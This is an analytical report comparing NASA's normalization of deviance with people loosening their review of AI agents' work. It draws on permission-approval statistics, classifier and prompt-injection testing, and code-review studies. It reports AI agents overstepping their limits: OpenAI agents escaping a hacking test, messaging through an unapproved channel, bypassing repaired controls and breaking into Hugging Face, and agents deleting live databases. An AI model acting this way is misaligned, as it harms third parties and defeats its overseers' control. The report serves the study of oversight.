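The argument is about whole companies, so applying it to one person who approves single plans is an extrapolation. False assurance carries over most easily, since the online shop's reviewer relied on it when she cited a dozen releases without trouble. Production pressure also carries over, because people use agents to save time and every check takes some of that time back. Structural secrecy needs more than one person, but it could arise if the reviewer's manager saw only the finished changes and never the exceptions behind them. An independent overseer's standards could erode only if the reviewer's employer appointed such an overseer.

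Some of the evidence for the argument is weak. Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof in AI development has shifted exactly as it did at NASA, so that people who urge caution must now make the case for it. They cite four works to support this claim, but three were published between 2014 and 2018, before the commercial race that followed the release of GPT-3.5 in late 2022, so those three can explain why such a shift might happen but cannot show that it did.

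Barkett and colleagues say they have no "smoking gun," and that the changes they point to, such as revisions to companies' safety policies, could mean either drift or learning. They propose a partial test. Companies that are learning should revise their policies after new information about safety, while companies that are drifting should revise them after moves by competitors. The test could work for approvals too. If a reviewer relaxes a rule just after a study of the agent's errors, that suggests learning, while relaxing it just before a deadline suggests drift.

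### Where the comparison breaks down

AI-made plans differ from Shuttle flights in ways that could make drift either more or less dangerous. The most obvious difference is speed. NASA took almost five years to complete 24 flights, whereas a reviewer who approves a plan every 20 minutes approves 24 in an eight-hour day. Reviewers also have more to check. Willison describes programmers going from 200 lines of code a day to 2,000, in a profession that built its procedures around the lower figure. A reviewer who reads 200 lines in an hour would need ten hours for 2,000, so she has to skim, rely on tests or stop reading.

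AI-made plans can also share the same flaw. When many people use one model, their successes are not independent evidence, just as the joints on one Shuttle were not independent when they all got cold on the same night. A thousand reviewers who each see one successful plan may therefore know much less than their combined record suggests. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which an agent on the app-building platform Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so that it blocked authorized users and let everyone else in. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

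A model update weakens the record further, because much of the evidence behind a standing approval comes from the old version. The approval may still apply to the new one. NASA had a similar problem when it changed the putty in the joints and kept counting earlier flights as experience. A reviewer who never adjusts to improvement wastes effort, and the new version may well be better on average, but it is not necessarily better on the particular tasks she has stopped checking.

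The reviewer also depends on the agent's description of its own work. If that description omits that the plan skips the payment tests, she may approve the plan without knowing about the exception. NASA depended on Thiokol's charts in a similar way, but its staff could question the engineers who had drawn them. A long history, clear documentation and thorough tests used to suggest that someone had worked carefully on a software project, but they are now less reliable signs. Willison says that he can use an agent to produce a project with all three in half an hour, and that he cannot tell it from a carefully made one by looking, even among his own projects.

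A software team can keep a complete record of what it approved, including the kind of exception that the booster project never logged. The online shop could search its records for every plan that skipped a test, see who approved it and compare the latest exception with the first. It could also repair the server and run the missing tests on all the earlier changes overnight, whereas NASA could not repeat its earlier launches in freezing weather.

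Mistakes in code are often reversible as well. According to a summary of the podcast Oxide and Friends, Willison said that coding agents work well because programmers can return to an earlier version of their code, and that they work badly where mistakes cannot be undone. When mistakes take little time to fix, lighter checks can be justified. In his May post, he repeats an argument by Jenny Wen, who leads design at the AI company Anthropic. Design teams worked slowly and carefully because engineers might spend three months building the wrong thing, so a team that can build it much faster can take more risks with the design. Such a team can sensibly accept a higher failure rate without having misjudged the risk.

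This defence works only for actions that somebody can undo. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds, and another that erased a whole section of a user's disk with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. A third removed a stranger from a waiting list while testing what it could do, and could not restore the person's place. They conclude that a designer cannot simply add an undo button afterwards, because reversal depends on what the agent had permission to destroy. In the online shop, the early exceptions affected code that the team could restore. Permission to change customer records carried a different kind of risk, but it looked to the reviewer like one more small step.

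The hardest part of the comparison is deciding which standard to use. The O-rings had one from the start, but a rule that a person must confirm every action may be only a vendor's cautious default, chosen before anybody knew how well the agent would work. Relaxing that default is not deviance if it was too strict to begin with. Barkett and colleagues make the related point that common practice becomes the baseline for new technologies because no mature standard exists.

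Whether relaxing review is justified depends on the reason for doing so. Willison's confidence in routine components comes from watching agents build many of them correctly, and he could test it by checking a sample. He has weaker grounds for using YOLO mode, because in December he could say only that it had not harmed him yet. Similarly, if the online shop's reviewer ran the payment tests on the dozen earlier changes and they all passed, she would have evidence that the agent handles changes of that kind well, but not that it can be trusted to alter customer records.

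## Is there evidence that checks on AI work are loosening?

Several measurements from 2026 show people checking AI work less closely than before, but the causes can differ. If people justify a lighter check by what they accepted earlier, their standard has moved. A lighter check reflects warranted trust if somebody has tested the agent on the kind of work it will now do unchecked. It reflects negligence if people never took a known precaution, or dropped it without asking whether it mattered. Counts of approvals and reviews rarely distinguish these causes, so the reasons people gave matter too.

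### How users answer permission requests

Most of the data on users comes from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent called Claude Code. By default, the agent used to ask permission before every command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 percent of permission requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97 percent. Anthropic may have measured the two figures differently, so they don't necessarily show a trend.

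A high approval rate also doesn't show that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of requests, and someone who never read them would approve 100 percent. Users do seem to read some of what they are asked to approve, because they reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before starting work. But they may reject a plan because they want a different feature, so the figure doesn't show how often they spot a risk.

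Standing approvals are better evidence that users have relaxed their checks. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in YOLO mode, which switches off permission checks.

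Automatic approval also becomes more common with experience. According to a summary by CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, a study that Anthropic published in February 2026 found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions and experienced users in over 40 percent. Another summary, *Measuring agent autonomy*, defines new users as those with fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users as those with 750 or more.

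Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that trust accumulates gradually, but adds that some users may just be adjusting the product to their preferences. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to hand over control from the start.

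According to *Measuring agent autonomy*, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5 to about 9 percent. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent as it works. That is reasonable when mistakes are slow or reversible, but nobody can step in in time when an agent deletes a database in nine seconds.

The growth of standing approvals is consistent with users lowering their standards for checking AI work, but it could also reflect warranted trust. The records show which setting users chose, but not whether they first checked a sample of the agent's work.

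### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic also tested whether people notice danger in a permission request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one routine prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

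The decline suggests people stop looking after a long run of harmless prompts. But about five in six testers missed the command even early on, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure.

This also differs from NASA's reviews of burned O-rings. A tester who clicks "approve" without reading has not judged the command acceptable, so "inattention" describes the result better than "normalization of deviance" in Vaughan's sense.

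The size of the effect is uncertain. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also doesn't report whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it did not, the people who had clicked through 50 prompts may already have been the fastest clickers. The company published the results to support a change in its own product, so they would be more convincing if an independent group repeated the test.

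### Replacing the human check

Anthropic changed the default to "auto mode", in which a second AI model, called a classifier, examines actions that could do harm and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's environment. Anthropic released the mode as a research preview in March 2026 and opened it to all users in July. On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

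The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the study. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped six that it let through. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack the system with hidden instructions, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.4 percent on the success rate. But the attempts were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios, and if each scenario counts once, the bound is about 4 percent. Trajectory Labs had also prepared the scenarios against an older model.

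The results on real mistakes were less reassuring. Anthropic had earlier collected 52 cases in which its agent tried to do more than an employee had authorised, and the classifier missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission. For example, the user might have approved a similar action before, but Anthropic comments that "one approval isn't a pattern." An automated reviewer can therefore still make the mistake of treating one acceptance as a precedent for the next.

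The company also changed what it compared the classifier with. In the earlier post, it wrote that for a user who carefully checks every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression." In August, it asked whether auto mode was as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. The new default has to be safer than users who mostly don't read each request, although the original default was built on the assumption that they would. NASA similarly compared O-ring damage with earlier damage instead of with the design.

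The substitution is easier to defend here because Anthropic stated the comparison openly and tested it, and because keeping the old default would not have made anyone read the prompts. Anthropic's decision looks more like warranted trust than drift for the kinds of command it tested, although the users' own standard of review had probably slipped. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, since business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes.

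### Code review under load

Many companies have a second check after permission requests, in which another programmer reads each pull request. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this check at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief gave engineers twelve months to double the number of merged pull requests per person with the help of AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

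The company reached its target in the tenth month, when developers submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests as in the baseline period. That figure includes company-wide changes that AI may not have caused. After adjusting for these, He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

Total volume grew 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company made up the difference mainly with automated review.

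Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for a similar change in open-source AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written pull requests, with late 2025 and the first half of 2026. They treated accounts with at least 300 merged pull requests in a quarter as automated "fleet operators." The table gives the main results of both studies.

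| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **One company (He and colleagues)** | | |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| **Open-source AI projects (Bodkin and colleagues)** | | |
| Human review where no AI use was detected | About 80% | About 80% |
| Human review of fleet operators' work | About 50% | Below 30% |
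| Comments per 1,000 lines, no AI use detected | 100 (index) | 46 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, AI use detected | 100 (index) | 36 |

If the percentages and the growth in volume share the same baseline, people at the company reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer gave twice as many approvals without comments but the same number of reviews with comments, so much of the additional human review was cursory.

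Reviewers in the open-source projects may also have had too much to review. Regular contributors submitted nearly three times as much code, so reviewers could have written as many comments as before and still covered each line less closely. Comments also fell on work that showed no signs of AI use, though some of that work may have included AI-written code that the researchers could not detect. The decline in reviews of fleet operators is less certain, because the typical rate fell only to 40 percent among repositories that were active throughout.

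Outcomes at the company did not visibly worsen. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that their measures miss security incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. Like a run of safe flights, a reversal rate that does not rise is weak evidence that the work is sound, because fewer faults may come to light in the short term if fewer people read the code.

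The company's case fits the pattern of a shifting standard, because people were expected to read less as the volume of work rose. Trust in automated reviewers would have been warranted if the company had first shown that they catch what people used to catch, but He and colleagues report no such test and note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate these tools. The engineers who approved without comment were not necessarily negligent, since they had twice the work and a public target to meet.

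Other studies conflict on how closely people review AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79 percent of merged pull requests made by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five coding agents received more comments on average than those written by people, although reviewers merged them faster. A study by He and colleagues likewise found that AI-written changes received about 9 percent more human comments than comparable work by the same developer.

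These findings are compatible, because reviewers may look harder at the AI-written changes they do review while a growing share gets no human review. Comparing AI and human work at a single point in time also can't show whether review has loosened.

### Access and supervision that lapse

Incident records also include cases where people gave up control without deciding to. Wang and colleagues sorted their 695 public incidents into 12 kinds of failure. Of the 44 cases where authority spread beyond its original purpose, 28 involved agents that worked largely on their own. Microsoft's Copilot assistant, for example, kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's permissions and then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. This was at least the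 second such disruption within months, and Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards.

Neither case shows that anyone reviewed the wider access and judged it acceptable. They look more like design faults, or negligence if the companies knew that permissions could spread this way. Amazon's delay after the earlier disruption is closer to drift, but the incident record doesn't include what Amazon's managers concluded at the time.

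A fatal Tesla crash is a clearer example of trust growing through use. The driver had used the car's Autopilot system for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, he had the system on for 37 minutes and his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite repeated warnings. He had apparently learned from uneventful trips to ignore the standard set by the warnings.

Wang and colleagues' collection is also incomplete. They examined 280 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 qualified, which suggests that they missed more than 200 in all.

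### Reading less inside the AI companies

People at AI companies also read less of their companies' code than they used to. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Anthropic reported that by August 2026, its Claude models led 26 percent of its research and development work, meaning that the model completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result.

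That definition requires approval but not understanding. Bodkin and colleagues contrast it with a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which said that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They argue that approval is meaningless if the approver does not understand the work. A company could satisfy the statement's wording with a signature from someone who had not read the work, much as NASA completed its readiness certificates without discussing the O-rings. However, the statement was a consensus among outside participants, so a company that falls short of it has not necessarily lowered its own standards.

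The quotations also come from only a few employees, and Bodkin and colleagues chose them to support their proposal for audits of human understanding. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a measure of how well its staff understand AI-written work. There is good evidence that practice has changed, but it remains unclear whether reviewers are justified in reading less.

### Warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in

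The best-documented case inside an AI laboratory is OpenAI's. In July 2026, its agents escaped from an isolated test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for ways to solve the test tasks. OpenAI's August technical report on the incident describes several earlier signs.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
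| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through an unapproved channel, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An outage, and then evidence that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses found |
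| 7 July | No new sign recorded | Resumed the hacking tests |

The agents began bypassing the repaired controls on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. It connected that activity to the attack the next day.

The decision of 27 June comes closest to Vaughan's pattern. Staff saw an anomaly, investigated it, judged it tolerable and let the work continue. But OpenAI does not give their reasons. If they reasoned that agents had done such things before without harm, their standard had loosened. If they did not understand what they were seeing, they misjudged it, perhaps negligently.

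OpenAI's response in early July resembles NASA's after flight 51-B, when engineers found a plausible cause, changed a procedure and closed the problem within a week. Staff repaired the weaknesses the agents had used and restarted the tests within two days. The repairs did not change the agents' tendency to look for a way round any obstacle, and the agents soon found another way.

Division of labour also played a part. OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the agents' message exchange or how much it mattered. Someone in the company had seen the exchange about six weeks earlier. This fits what Vaughan called structural secrecy.

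Two months is a short time for a standard to drift, and the report doesn't show staff using one accepted event to justify the next. Hindsight can also make a warning look clearer than it was. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But an outsider can't tell whether the June alert stood out or was one of hundreds, because the number of similar alerts that staff correctly dismissed isn't reported.

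No outside investigator has tested this account of May and June. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their report can therefore confirm how the agents behaved during the break-in, but not what OpenAI knew beforehand.

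OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, and that this behaviour increased during one training run. It discovered this in a later review with improved methods, so the finding is not evidence that staff had known about the behaviour and accepted it.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents clearly acting against a user's intentions. About half came from documents that AI developers had published, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models. These are the closest AI counterpart to the burned O-rings, since companies recorded the anomalies and went on to release further models. Unlike Marshall's managers, who kept some warnings from their superiors, the companies made these cases public. METR cannot rule out worse incidents that companies kept to themselves or never noticed.

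### Was it negligence?

METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own incident after it later ran its automatic review system on a sample of the agents' actions. The system, which was used in customers' products but not in the tests, flagged many of those actions as dangerous.

OpenAI had a reason to switch off some safeguards, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. That reason applies to a safeguard that makes a model refuse hacking tasks, but much less to monitoring that only detects an escape, since an alarm need not affect the test result. Leaving such monitoring off looks more like negligence than drift, unless OpenAI had once used it in these tests and then stopped, and there is no sign of that in its report.

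Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, largely support this reading. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately, and argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the break-in. But they also argue that companies need more than 30-year-old security practice, because controlling more capable agents will take further research. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

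The missing monitoring can be explained as a precaution OpenAI never took, rather than a standard it lowered. That doesn't explain the whole incident, because OpenAI did have a rule that these agents should stay inside their test environment, and its staff let a test continue after seeing signs of trouble. Negligence in setting up the tests and tolerance of warnings could both have contributed.

Kapoor and Narayanan also find some reassurance in the incident. They had predicted that misbehaving agents would attract attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. They think events have confirmed this, and note that the public reacted fiercely even though the damage was fairly small. Earlier research on near misses partly supports their argument, since airlines improved after events where the danger was obvious. But the weaker signs in May and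 June did not stop OpenAI's tests, and small failures help only if someone with the authority to stop work hears about them and takes them seriously.

### The pauses

OpenAI's response after 20 July was much stricter. It blocked the hacking test and cut the test environment off from the internet. By 23 July, it had reported shutting down all work with the family of models involved, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 25 July, it halted all training and use of the main model responsible and the models derived from it. Axios reported in late August that the company was still pausing some work and had delayed the release of its next model, Astra, while it reconsidered its safety practices.

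Before it lost Challenger, NASA never paused flights over O-ring damage, so these pauses are evidence against the idea that OpenAI had come to treat escaped agents as normal. Anthropic and Meta disclosed failures too, saying in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Kapoor and Narayanan note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to "pace the frontier" because safety work is not keeping up with what AI can do.

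But the pauses came after the agents had harmed another company and that company had publicly disclosed it. Organisations often tighten their rules after an accident, even when their standards had drifted beforehand. OpenAI was also under legal pressure by late August, when Axios reported a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general and requests from other states to preserve documents. A pause in late June, before anyone outside the company had been harmed, would have been stronger evidence that its standards had held.

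The terms for restarting work are more informative than the pauses. On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its tests after repairing the known weaknesses. After the break-in, it required separate approval for each kind of work, with limits on network access and additional monitoring. It did not automatically clear even lower-risk hacking tests. Staff must now justify resuming a test, whereas in June the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

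## What stops an accepted anomaly from becoming the new standard?

OpenAI's rules for restarting its tests put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to resume, and the Columbia accident investigators wanted NASA to do the same. This kind of rule interrupts only one step in the drift. An organisation can accept an anomaly for a single flight or software change and still keep its original standard. The standard changes when people treat what they accepted as the new limit, or keep accepting it after the original reason no longer applies. The table uses the O-ring record to match seven remedies to the steps they interrupt.

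| Step in the drift | Remedy | What it could have changed for the O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers compare damage with the last accepted case | Judge every case against the reference standard | Erosion "within experience base" would still have counted as an anomaly |
| A permission outlasts its reason | Give every waiver an end date | Somebody would have had to argue again for the 1983 waiver |
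| Each case looks isolated | Count all cases, including flights without damage | Engineers would have seen damage on all four of the coldest flights |
| Engineers explain a bad result after seeing it | Write the limit, and the response to exceeding it, before the flight | The 0.171 inches of erosion on 51-B would have triggered that response |
| The manager who lifts a restriction also answers for the schedule | Give waivers to a technical authority outside the schedule | Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint |
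| An objection ends with the meeting | Answer dissent in writing and send both papers up | Aldrich would have read Thiokol's first recommendation |
| Survival reassures people | Ask what would have happened with worse luck | After 51-C, reviewers would have asked what would happen if the second ring failed too |

The O-ring record also shows how some of these remedies can fail. An end date achieves little if the same person renews the permission each time, as Mulloy did. A written limit needs to state which cases it covers, or engineers can exempt an awkward case afterwards, as they did with 51-B.

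A reference standard can also be wrong, so people need a way to change it. *A Look Ahead*, part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report, advised NASA to adjust standards "only under the most rigorous, safety-driven process." But the Board found that shortly before Columbia's last launch, tests had shown that several of the rings joining the boosters to the External Tank were too weak. The rule required them to withstand 1.4 times the greatest expected load. To keep to the launch schedule, the chairman of a review meeting lowered the figure to 1.25 after a cursory briefing.

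### What NASA changed after Columbia

Foam had come off the same part of the tank before the 1.67-pound piece that doomed Columbia. Two missions before the accident, a piece dented a booster's electronics cover, and NASA cleared the next flight by repeating the justification it had used for earlier foam losses. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced part of the problem to the Shuttle program's simultaneous control of schedule, cost, safety and waivers.

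The Board therefore recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical standards, analyse trends and verify for itself that each Shuttle was ready to launch. Only this authority could grant waivers. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, so a project manager could no longer drop a problem from the list by calling it expected. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

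NASA first gave this authority to individual experts, who held warrants from the chief engineer and drew on a common headquarters fund. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reported private complaints about how long they took to evaluate risk before the first flight, although the head of the mission management team praised their "serious independent engineering evaluation." After that flight, Michael Griffin, NASA's new administrator, moved the authority into the existing engineering departments. It stayed outside the program managers' chain of command but no longer belonged to a separate body like the one the Board had described.

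In June 2005 a panel of outside experts, the Return to Flight Task Group (2005), found that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations that the Board wanted completed before another launch. One of the three it had not met was the first, to stop the tank shedding foam. The group warned that the tank would always shed debris, "perhaps even pieces large enough to do significant damage." It also found that engineers had worked to a limit on debris size that did not match what the orbiter could later be shown to survive.

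Seven members of the group were more critical. In the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005), they described mandatory requirements that became "goals" when they proved difficult. NASA sometimes built or modified hardware before anyone had written the requirement it was supposed to meet. Investigators had often criticised the program for its many waivers, so the tank project listed its unmet certification items in a "Verification Limitations Document" and said it therefore needed no waivers. A reform meant to reduce exceptions can thus lead people to rename them, which makes them harder to count.

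William Readdy, who had led the return-to-flight effort, complained that the seven had rewritten their criticism after the launch, according to Government Executive's *Task force members rap NASA effort to return shuttle to flight* (2005). The seven said they had written all their observations before it. Richard Covey, the group's co-chairman, thought NASA was accepting risk appropriately. He told Kestenbaum (2005), in *Report Questions Some NASA Procedures*, "You have to go fly to learn a lot of things."

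### Foam falls again

Discovery launched on that first flight, STS-114, in July 2005. A one-pound piece of foam broke away from a wind deflector on the tank and, according to *NASA Clears Foam Debris Issue for Next Shuttle Flight*, missed the orbiter. NASA treated this as a failure, although before Columbia it had kept flying after foam losses that did no serious harm. It kept the Shuttle on the ground for almost a year and removed the deflectors, which held about 35 pounds of foam.

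NASA had in effect asked what damage the foam would have done with worse luck. The reforms may deserve some credit, but everyone involved also remembered Columbia. The Board had predicted that this memory would lead to "scrupulous attention to detail" for a time and that the effort would then fade, so a strict decision two years after an accident is an easy test for any remedy.

### The disputed launch of STS-121

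The next flight was a harder test. With the deflectors gone, the ice-frost ramps, which covered 37 metal brackets on the tank, were the worst remaining foam hazard. Engineers had found cracks under the foam. Harwood (2006) reported in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that the largest piece known to have come off a ramp weighed about 0.09 pounds. Computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away and, at the worst time and place, destroy the vehicle.

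NASA's engineers rated the hazard "probable/catastrophic," meaning they expected it to destroy a Shuttle at some point in about 100 flights. Discovery would be the first Shuttle to fly with a system that NASA formally classed as an unacceptable risk. A group of propulsion engineers from three NASA centres wrote that a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program," according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006).

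At the Flight Readiness Review in June 2006, NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, both voted against launching. Each added a handwritten note to the flight certificate saying he would not oppose a launch, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the Shuttle. O'Connor explained that he had voted no to make sure the decision went to the highest level, and NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to fly.

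Griffin gave his reasons in NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006). He doubted that the hazard was "probable," because the Shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps, which had never caused a loss. This argument from the experience base was weak. By the formula for a run of successes, 114 flights are consistent with a risk of up to 2.6 percent per flight. At that rate, NASA would have had about a one-in-three chance of losing a Shuttle in the next 16 flights. The record was also consistent with the engineers' judgment. If "probable" meant a 50 percent chance of a loss in 100 flights, there would still be a 45 percent chance of completing 114 flights without one.

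The tank had also changed, and no earlier Shuttle had flown without the deflectors. Engineers had studied the change with wind-tunnel tests and analysis, and expected no unusual conditions around the ramps.

Griffin's argument about the crew was better. The foam could not stop the Shuttle from reaching orbit, where astronauts could now inspect it for damage. They could then wait on the station for the Shuttle Atlantis to rescue them. But Atlantis would have launched with the same ramps, and O'Connor admitted that approving the rescue would be a difficult decision.

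NASA also had reasons not to wait for a quick repair. Spaceflight Now reported that a redesigned ramp had lost a large chunk of foam in a wind tunnel, while the old design lost only a little. Bill Gerstenmaier, who ran NASA's space operations, said engineers could not explain why the cracks had not caused larger losses. He said something seemed to be protecting the tank, "but we don't know what that is." He thought NASA needed to fly to get the data for a better design.

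As in 1985, NASA accepted an anomaly it did not understand, but this time it handled the decision differently. It kept the hazard in the unacceptable category, so the standard did not change. Wayne Hale, the Shuttle program manager, said the risk was too great to accept alone and referred the decision to his superiors. The objections were recorded on the certificate, and the official who overruled them publicly explained why.

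Other safeguards were missing. Hale and Griffin wanted to use the old ramps for only a few more flights, but neither gave a number or a date at the briefing. Griffin regarded the safety chief and the chief engineer as advisers, whereas the Board had wanted a technical authority with sole power over waivers. The Shuttle also had to retire in 2010, and Griffin acknowledged that finishing the station by then meant taking some risk with the vehicle.

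As the launch approached, O'Connor saw "a little bit of a shift toward more comfort" among the engineers, although NASA had not altered the ramps. He attributed the shift to better models and data. If he was right, the engineers had learned something, but the shift could equally have been the start of drift. Nobody could have told the two apart without writing down in advance which findings would justify more confidence.

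Discovery flew in July 2006 and returned safely, as did every later Shuttle until the fleet retired in 2011. Those 21 flights are too few to show that Griffin was right.

### Starliner and Orion

NASA has since made two more contested decisions about known anomalies. Boeing's Starliner capsule took its first crew to the space station in June 2024. NASA had approved the launch with a small helium leak in the propulsion system, after engineers judged that the capsule could still fly safely even if the leak grew. More leaks appeared in flight, and five of the capsule's 28 small manoeuvring thrusters stopped working on the way to the station. Thrusters had also failed on an uncrewed flight in 2022, so the decision to launch a crew could be criticized as normalization of deviance.

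The decision about the return was stricter. Engineers fired a similar thruster on the ground and found signs that heat could make a seal swell and restrict the flow of propellant. Boeing considered the capsule safe enough for the crew, but NASA could not predict the thrusters' performance well enough and brought the capsule home empty that September. It landed safely, and the two astronauts returned in a SpaceX vehicle in March 2025. NASA had treated its doubt about the thrusters as a reason to keep the crew off the capsule, and the safe landing did not make that a mistake.

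NASA's Orion capsule came back from the uncrewed Artemis I mission in December 2022 with charred material missing from its heat shield in more than 100 places. Engineers had expected the shield to wear away evenly. They reproduced the damage in ground tests and concluded that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it. In December 2024 NASA decided to keep the shield already fitted for the crewed Artemis II mission and change the capsule's path through the atmosphere so that less gas would build up.

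Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who flew on STS-114, argued publicly that NASA did not understand the problem well enough to risk a crew. NASA cited its tests and an independent review that agreed about the cause. NASA's case was stronger than Thiokol's after 51-C, because the engineers had reproduced the damage and then changed the conditions that produced it. Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon and back safely in April 2026. One safe flight is weak evidence that the risk was low, so the better test is whether the damage to the shield matched what engineers had predicted for the new path.

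### Remedies for AI-made plans

The reviewer in the online shop could use several of these remedies. For AI agents, they are mostly proposals, and the case for them rests largely on NASA's experience.

**Dated approvals.** When she allows a plan to skip the payment tests, she could limit the permission to invoice-date corrections and have it expire on Friday. The software would then block such plans unless the permission was renewed. A colleague should decide whether to renew it and ask for new evidence, such as the results of running the missing tests on earlier changes. Access to the customer database would end with the task that required it.

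**Fresh review of old approvals.** Someone who doesn't know the earlier verdicts could judge a random sample of approved plans, mixed with some rejected ones, against the shop's original rules. If 5 percent of the old approvals broke those rules, a sample of 60 approvals would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that did. The reviewer should see only what was known at the time, since knowing that a plan worked could make it look safer. The Board recommended similar sampling of NASA's maintenance records after finding 310 cases in one sample where paperwork with unfinished steps had passed three or more layers of checking.

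A manager could slip plans with known flaws into the review queue, in a system that can't carry them out, and count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 30 out of 40, her detection rate is 75 percent, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 59 to 87 percent. If she also found nine real flaws in the same period, there were probably about 12 in total, so she probably missed about three. This estimate assumes that real flaws are as easy to spot as the planted ones.

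Anthropic tried this method in an experiment with its hired testers. The experiment showed that planted flaws can reveal a failing check that approval counts would hide. It did not test whether people become more careful when they know that some requests are planted.

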